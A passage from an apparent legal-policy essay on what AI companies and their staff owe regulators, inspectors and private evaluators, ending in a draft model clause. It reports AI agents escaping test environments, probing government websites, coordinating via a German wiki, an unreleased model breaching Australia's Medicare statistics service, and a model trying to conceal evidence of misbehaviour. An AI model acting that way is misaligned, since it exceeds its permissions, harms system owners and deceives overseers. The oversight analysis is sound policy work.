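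Part of the dispute concerns OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks, and under SB 53's narrow definition, the company may not have had to report most of them to the Office of Emergency Services.

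The state accuses OpenAI of otherwise giving it only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI also left detailed questions unanswered. A subpoena is compulsory, and the state can ask a court to enforce it, but a company can dispute its scope. Giving little information is also different from giving false information.

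The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the company did this through a contract or policy that stopped covered employees from going to the Attorney General, it may have breached SB 53's whistleblower provisions too.

OpenAI disputes the accusations. Its spokesman told the Associated Press in a statement that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

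Other plaintiffs also rely on general consumer and competition law. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging it used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT. In November four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups can't collect SB 53's civil penalties, so they need another statute.

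### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 banned large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's SB 53. The final rule on false statements appears to follow SB 53, including its good-faith exception. If so, the rule would be easier to enforce against careless developers, because the state would not have to prove they knew a statement was false, but it would no longer expressly mention omissions. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

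Illinois's SB 315 contains audit duties, which California's legislators had dropped from their own bill. An audit duty gives an outsider a reason to ask for records and explanations. But an engineer who gives a false answer isn't automatically liable, because a law can require an audit without making it an offence to mislead the auditor.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the completeness duty in nuclear regulation. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. The request must state its purpose, what the Commission wants, the deadline and the possible fines. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

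Suppose the Commission asks a company for all its tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and an employee carelessly leaves out the three in which the model did best. The company can be fined even though everything it sent is accurate, because the answer is incomplete and negligence is enough for a fine. If an official asks the same employee about cyberattacks over lunch, the formal procedure in Article 91 doesn't apply. The EU rule therefore works well for written requests but poorly for routine contact.

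Article 99 covers answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, which governments designate to check certain high-risk products. The maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Many notified bodies are private firms, so European law already penalises companies for misleading some private assessors, but only when the assessor has an official role and has requested the information. The fines in both articles fall on the company, not on the employee who wrote the answer.

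### Talking to a federal tester

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with its predecessor in 2024. CAISI doesn't license models, and a company can decline to take part.

Suppose a CAISI tester asks a researcher whether a model has ever escaped its test environment, and the researcher says no, although she knows of two escapes. The false statements statute probably covers her answer, even if she gave it voluntarily. The interview that led to John Schulte's conviction was also voluntary, and CAISI's authority to test models should satisfy the statute's jurisdiction requirement under *Rodgers*.

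Her lawyer's best argument would be that the lie was not material because no approval depended on the answer. But the tester still had to decide which tests to run and what to warn other agencies about, and an escape could affect both decisions.

The statute is less useful against omissions. If the researcher says the model hasn't escaped "in our latest tests" and leaves out two escapes in the spring, her words may be literally true, and prosecutors would face the same difficulties as with any other half-truth. A concealment charge normally requires a legal duty to disclose, and even if a company promised in a voluntary agreement to share such incidents, that promise may not count as one.

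The same statute applies to answers given to federal investigators. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating companies across the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. An employee who deletes records to keep them from the Commission also risks up to 20 years in prison.

Lying to a state agency is usually outside section 1001, unless the state is handling a federal matter, as Kentucky was with its water readings. SB 53 could create such a link because it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. If a developer chose that route and had to report to a federal agency, a knowing lie in the report would be a federal matter.

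### Embedded evaluators and accord auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might sit near the researchers and ask much the same questions as a resident inspector, but would normally work for a private organisation.

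If the researcher tells such an evaluator that the model has never escaped, section 1001 probably doesn't apply, because her answer concerns a private arrangement and not a matter before a federal agency. That could change if the evaluator were collecting information for CAISI. Under *Yermian*, prosecutors would not have to prove that she actually knew a federal agency was involved. The possibility that a federal official will one day read the evaluator's published report seems too remote to bring her answer under section 1001, since the statute would then cover almost any public statement about AI.

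Other federal crimes would cover only some lies to evaluators. Wire fraud, for example, could apply if a company deceived an evaluator as part of a scheme to get investors' money, but not if a researcher lied only to avoid an awkward conversation.

The strongest obligation on staff is therefore likely to come from their employer. A company can order its researchers to answer evaluators fully and dismiss anyone who lies. It can also promise the evaluator full answers in a contract, though if it breaks that promise, the evaluator may only be able to leave or sue. These measures don't help much when the company itself wants to hide something.

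SB 53 offers a partial remedy because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies regardless of the audience. If a large developer misleads an embedded evaluator about such a risk in a formal briefing, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess these risks, and to follow those frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to tell embedded evaluators about every known escape, that promise would be legally enforceable. The developer could later weaken the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

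The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, adds outside auditors. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" under which the companies commit to strong internal controls. Such an accord can't make it a crime for an employee to mislead an auditor. If the auditors began reporting to a federal official, a knowing lie to an auditor would be more likely to fall under section 1001.

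Financial auditors have much stronger protection. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 13b2-2, directors and officers of companies that issue securities must not make materially false or misleading statements to the accountants who audit them, or leave out facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. Although the accountants work for private firms, public law imposes this duty, and it binds individuals. The rule covers financial audits and related filings, so it wouldn't normally apply to an auditor checking whether a company can contain its AI agents.

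| Recipient | Source of duty | False statements | Omissions | Individual liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or another federal agency | Section 1001 | Bans knowing, wilful and material lies | Usually only where a separate duty requires disclosure | Up to 5 years in prison in most cases |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; large developers also about their frameworks | Developers must report specified incidents; large developers must also send risk summaries | None under SB 53 |
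| California Attorney General | Subpoena; SB 53; Unfair Competition Law | State can act against misleading statements | Company must supply what an enforceable subpoena demands | Possible under state criminal law, for example for destroying evidence |
| New York authorities, from 2027 | RAISE Act | Appears close to SB 53 | Required reports; probably no general completeness duty | The Act's civil penalties fall on the developer |
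| European Commission | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Fines for incorrect or misleading replies to formal requests | Fines for incomplete replies too | None under these articles |
| EU national authorities and notified bodies | EU AI Act, Article 99 | Fines for incorrect or misleading replies to requests | Fines for incomplete replies too | Usually none for employees |
| Private embedded evaluator | Contract and company policy; SB 53 for the developer's own statements | SB 53 covers some misleading statements by the company | Only what the contract or safety framework promises | Usually dismissal or discipline, not prosecution |
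| White House accord auditor | Voluntary accord, plus any contract | No penalty in the accord; SB 53 may cover some company statements | Only what the company has agreed to disclose | Usually dismissal or discipline, unless a federal matter is involved |

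## Whether AI lab staff should owe the same duties to on-site inspectors

Suppose the US government posted inspectors inside the largest AI companies. The argument that staff should owe them the duties that nuclear and bank staff already owe has four premises:

1. Inspectors will depend on what staff tell them.
2. Existing duties leave important gaps.
3. Similar duties work in other industries.
4. A well-drafted law can limit the cost in candour.

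### Why an inspector would need to ask

AI companies record much of what their systems do, but an inspector would probably still need help from staff because the records are enormous. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An inspector would need more than 300 years of nonstop work to spend ten seconds on each of a billion runs.

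Outsiders have sometimes investigated AI companies without questioning anyone there. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes an investigation by Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems. Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, and it gave the company data it had found on the open web. An inspector with access to the company's logs could investigate further by searching them with software.

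Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, though, and an inspector with logs still has to know what to search for. An inspector can also learn little from logs about what employees knew. For example, AI agents used a German wiki as a message board, and when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. Researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down, but an on-site inspector could have asked the employees directly.

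Inspectors at AI companies may therefore rely less on staff than nuclear inspectors do to learn what happened, but just as much to learn what people knew and why they acted as they did.

### What new duties would add

Knowingly lying to a government inspector is already a federal crime, so new duties would mainly cover careless errors, omissions, and answers to private evaluators. California's SB 53 covers some of these, but ARI, an advocacy group, complains that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

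ARI's criticism also suggests an objection to new duties of truthfulness. ARI points out that a company could comply with SB 53 while saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A duty of completeness would give an inspector a fuller account of that inaction but would not require the company to act. On this view, Congress should write safety standards first.

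Before those standards exist, an inspector can still use what she learns to warn another agency or the owner of a computer system that an agent has entered. She may also learn which standards are worth writing. But a duty to answer completely is of little use unless she is free to choose the questions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, and set the terms of their review. Fortune reports that the review was limited to roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff could have answered every question within that scope truthfully without mentioning the other incident.

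### Whether duties from other industries would work

The evidence that these duties work elsewhere is thin, and staff at Davis-Besse misled the NRC despite them. The experiments with Danish taxpayers and Indian pollution auditors offer some indirect support. Inspectors may be well placed to check what staff at AI companies tell them, because they can compare an answer with logs that the speaker didn't write. But AI companies differ from nuclear plants and banks in ways that could make the duties harder to apply.

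The most obvious difference is that AI companies have no operating licence to lose. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in less than 11 minutes. The maximum fine under the EU's rule on information requests is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company. If the regulator caught one lie in ten, the EU fine would deter lies worth up to $150 million. The power to delay a major product launch may be a better deterrent to lies that protect the launch.

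AI companies also have few settled standards for what to report. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning unintended behaviour by AI systems. A duty to report everything material could therefore expose them to the same "uncontrollable" liability that nuclear firms complained about in 1985. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing reportable events, and OpenAI's published criteria would make a reasonable first draft. According to Republic World's *OpenAI's Agents Meddled With US Govt Sites*, the company notifies outside organisations when its models may have bypassed their security controls or impaired an online service, or when misaligned behaviour has harmed their websites.

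Facts about AI systems change quickly, so a statement that was right on Monday may be wrong by Friday. Requiring staff to date every important statement and correct it if it becomes wrong would help, but a duty to update every remark whenever a new test finishes would overwhelm both staff and inspectors. It would be enough to require updates to written statements that an inspector is still relying on.

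Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. An inspector might see an unreleased model's training method and later take a job with a rival. The law could temporarily bar her from working for another developer, and compensate companies for leaks as the chemical weapons law does. It would also have to protect other people's secrets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's AI agents had found vulnerabilities in other companies' systems and that those companies should decide whether to disclose them. The inspector would need to know about these vulnerabilities, but a public report could help criminals use them.

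Finally, staff may disagree about the risk itself. If most of a safety team thinks a model is safe to release but two members think it could help someone build a weapon, the company can honestly tell an inspector that it considers the model safe. After *Omnicare*, it probably wouldn't have to list every private doubt, but it would have to disclose a dangerous recipe that the two dissenters got the model to produce. The duty should cover the evidence behind a serious disagreement without requiring the company to prove which side is right. The inspector can interview the dissenters privately.

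### Keeping the cost in candour down

The NRC rarely penalises honest spoken mistakes, but this is a matter of enforcement policy, which its commissioners can depart from. An AI researcher who reads only the rule will see that any material mistake puts her company in breach, and may not share her hunches with inspectors.

Congress could put the protection for honest spoken mistakes in the statute, where a researcher can rely on it. That protection would not stop a company from disciplining her if her answers embarrassed it, so she would also need protection from retaliation for speaking honestly to an inspector.

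Requiring complete spoken answers may still discourage staff from volunteering problems, but how much is uncertain. The regulator could try to measure this by applying the completeness duty to written answers at every company, but to spoken answers at only half of them for the first year, and comparing how many problems staff volunteer in each group. With perhaps six companies, the result would be rough, but it would be better evidence than anyone has for nuclear plants.

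At least one company has accepted part of the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australian politicians in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said this while apologising for a late report, and a company's duty to report incidents is much easier to accept than personal liability for researchers.

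### Four weeks before the email to Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model research how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to the company's account, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model instead gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

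The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). Information Age reported that documents a minister later tabled in parliament show OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.

The NRC's notification rule gives a licensee two working days from "identifying the information". A similar rule for AI companies could have produced very different deadlines, depending on what counts as identifying it:

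| Event that starts the clock | Date | Deadline | Lateness of the 10 September email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in | 19 June | 23 June | 79 days |
| The security team records the incident | 12 August at the latest | 14 August | At least 27 days |
| The company recognises that the incident is significant | Unknown | Unknown | None, if recognition came on 8 September or later |

Under the NRC's wording, the notice period would start only when the company itself recognised that the incident was significant for public safety or security. OpenAI could have argued that it never recognised this, because the agent was looking for statistics and, as far as the company knew, had reached no patient records. It described most of the incidents in its wider review as lower severity. A regulator could reply that an agent had run commands on a government health server without permission, and that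 the security team's record was an objective sign that OpenAI understood this. The rule might therefore have required OpenAI to give notice by 14 August, or might not have required notice at all.

A rule requiring notice whenever an AI system entered an outside computer without permission would remove most of that argument. The notice period would begin once anyone responsible at the company had good reason to believe this had happened. In this case, that was no later than 12 August.

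Even that rule would not have helped during the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. If the reporting period started with the breach, the company would have been in violation before it knew there was anything to report. A better remedy for that delay is a separate duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet and to review alerts within a fixed time.

An AI rule should also require firms to notify both the regulator and the owner of a damaged system. The NRC's rule requires a firm to tell the regulator but not the owner. Under a rule like that, an American inspector might have known about the Medicare portal by 14 August while Services Australia still did not. The email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until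 nine days after the email arrived. A company should have to send its notice to a contact the government has named for emergencies.

The email's contents raise a different problem, because its opening sounds like a routine tip. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the opening, in which OpenAI reports "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". It would be hard to call this a misleading omission, though, because the email went on to explain that an OpenAI model had used the vulnerability to read internal files and create a test file.

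OpenAI's statement about credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system, is harder to defend. The company wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed them. It apologised for its response 18 days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The account that Gibson reproduces includes credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia.

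If OpenAI discovered this after sending the email, its original statement was an honest mistake that it later corrected. If the August record already mentioned credentials, the email was at least careless. An inspector with access to that record could find out which happened.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A strict duty of completeness could discourage early notices, because they nearly always leave something out. The law should therefore treat a first notice as complete if the company reports what it knows and says what it is still checking.

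### Who should answer for errors and lies

If only companies were liable, a researcher would face no legal penalty for a mistake. She would also have no new duty to cite if her manager asked her to mislead a private evaluator. If individuals were liable for every error, few researchers would want to talk to an inspector.

The nuclear rules avoid both problems by requiring companies to give accurate information and punishing individuals for deliberate misconduct. An AI law could do the same, with civil penalties for companies whose information is materially wrong and criminal penalties only for people who knowingly deceive. When an employee answers with careless disregard for the truth, the regulator could fine the company more heavily without prosecuting the employee.

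The law should state whether deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. Uncertainty about this may explain why David Geisen's conviction stood but the NRC's order against him was overturned.

The NRC's leniency towards spoken answers would need adapting for AI companies, where many conversations happen in chat messages that may take ten seconds to write. A researcher who types "I think it passed" should get the same leniency as one who says it in a corridor, so the law should make leniency depend on how much time she had to answer rather than on whether she typed. An inspector who intends to rely on an important answer can send the company a note of it and allow two days for corrections. After that, the answer can be treated as a considered one.

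Contractors may know things that employees don't. For example, a firm that builds test environments may be the first to learn that one has an open connection to the internet. AI companies should answer for their contractors, as nuclear licensees do under the Enforcement Policy text that Wright approved. Contractors should also owe the duty directly when an inspector questions them. Otherwise, Congress would recreate the gap that James Lieberman asked the NRC to close for reactor vendors.

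### Private evaluators and foreign inspectors

Governments may not be able to hire enough people who understand frontier models, so they may want to authorise private evaluators. If lying to an evaluator is to be a crime, staff need to know which evaluators have that status. The agency should appoint them in writing, decide the scope of their work and pay them from a fund that the companies can't control. A consultant whom the company hires for its own purposes should not have this protection merely because they work in the same office.

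The evaluator should owe the agency a duty of completeness too, since an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may be tempted to soften its findings. The evaluator should not have the power to impose fines or bring charges, since otherwise a company could be judged by an organisation that also sells advice to its competitors.

International inspectors would raise harder questions about secrecy, but the Medicare case shows why other countries might want them. The chemical weapons law has no rule on false answers to inspectors. An AI treaty should come with such a rule in domestic law, and perhaps with an American escort who hears what staff say. The parties would also have to agree whether inspectors could report directly to a country whose systems an AI agent had entered.

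### Silence and legal privilege

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give answers that could incriminate her. A researcher who secretly deleted test transcripts could decline to tell an inspector what happened to them, but she couldn't lawfully say that they never existed. Companies don't have this privilege, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records can't withhold them from a subpoena, even if producing them would incriminate him personally.

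If Congress made companies dismiss anyone who refused to answer an inspector, employees who did answer could become harder to prosecute. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers had to answer questions or lose their jobs, and the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using their answers against them. A court might treat a researcher's answers the same way, because the government would have ordered her employer to dismiss her for staying silent. It would be safer to let her decline and require the company to answer through someone else.

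Lawyer-client privilege would protect some of what a company learns after an incident. If its lawyers interview researchers about an escaped agent, the inspector can't normally demand the lawyers' notes. But under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. The company would still have to say that the agent escaped and hand over its logs. It should also tell the inspector when it is withholding a document and why. Congress could let companies share privileged documents with inspectors without losing the privilege against everyone else, as it already does for banks.

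### When an AI system writes the answer

No person can read billions of runs, so companies will probably use AI systems to search their logs and draft replies to inspectors. Suppose an inspector asks how many agents left their test environments last month. A model searches the logs and drafts the answer "three". An employee sends that answer to the inspector, but the correct number is five.

The company should be responsible for that answer, just as it would be if an employee had miscounted. The company chose the tool, can test it, and benefits from the time saved. The employee has committed no crime if she believed the number. If she knew that the model often missed escapes and didn't care, she acted with careless disregard. If she told the model to leave out two escapes, she lied, and it is no defence that software wrote the sentence.

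Checking a few runs by hand would not show whether the model is reliable, because escapes are rare. If one run in a million contains an escape, a random sample of 300 runs has about a 0.03% chance of including one. The company could instead insert records of 50 known escapes into a copy of the logs. If the model found only 30, the employee would know that "three" was probably too low, and she should tell the inspector about the test.

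GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to have evidence of misbehaviour concealed suggest that AI systems can also produce false accounts that no human intended. If a model wrote a misleading log and nobody at the company knew, no person would have the knowledge or purpose that the criminal statutes require. This is one of the best reasons for a completeness duty that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Companies should also keep software-generated logs that the model can't alter, and label any summary that a model wrote.

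Another difficulty is that a monitoring system may flag a breach without anyone reading the alert. If the law treats the company as knowing about the breach immediately, the two-day deadline may pass over a long weekend, and the company has a reason to make its monitoring less sensitive. If an unread alert never counts as knowledge, the company can avoid the duty by leaving alerts unread. The law could require someone to review serious alerts within one working day, and start the two-day period when that review happens or should have happened.

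### A model clause

A short law along these lines might read:

1. *Accuracy.* Information that a developer or its contractor gives an inspector, and every record that this law requires either to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Information is material if it could influence what an inspector examines, tests or reports.
2. *Notice.* A developer must notify the inspectorate and the system's owner within two working days after it has, or should have after reviewing an alert, good reason to believe that its AI system entered an outside computer system without permission. The first notice may be partial if it says so.
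3. *Honest mistakes.* The inspectorate may not penalise a developer or contractor for an answer that someone gave without time to check, if that person reasonably believed it was accurate and complete and the firm corrects it within two working days of discovering the error.
4. *Deceit.* It is a crime for any person to knowingly give an inspector materially false information, or to knowingly withhold material information in order to mislead an inspector. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. A person may decline to answer if the answer could incriminate that person.
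5. *AI systems.* A developer answers for information that an AI system writes for an inspector as if an employee had written it.
6. *Inspectors.* "Inspector" includes an evaluator whom the inspectorate has authorised in writing, and an international inspector whom a treaty admits.

Suppose that on Monday night an AI agent escapes its test environment, enters a university's server and reads some files. On Tuesday morning an inspector stops the researcher in charge and asks whether anything left the test environment overnight.

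The researcher says no because she has seen a summary that lists no problems. That afternoon she reads an alert about the server, realises her mistake and phones the inspector. Her answer was inaccurate, and it was material because the inspector had moved on to something else. But she had no time to check, believed what she said and corrected it the same day, so paragraph 3 protects the company. She has committed no crime, but the company still has to notify the university.

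Now suppose she has read the alert before the inspector arrives. She replies, "The agent found a security hole in a university's website, and we're telling them about it." This is true, but she leaves out that the agent used the hole to read files. The company has breached paragraph 1, since the inspector would probably have asked for the logs if told about the files. Paragraph 3 doesn't help, because the researcher could not reasonably have thought her answer complete. If she was only being brief, the company faces a civil penalty and she faces no charge. If she left out the files so the inspector would not ask for the logs, she has committed a crime under paragraph 4.

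In the last version, her manager tells her to say that nothing got out, and she does. She is guilty under paragraph 4, even if the inspector has already seen the alert. Prosecutors can charge the manager with causing the lie, and the company owes a civil penalty. If the manager then has an AI system write a clean test report for the inspector's file, he has also violated section 1519 by falsifying a record to mislead a federal official.
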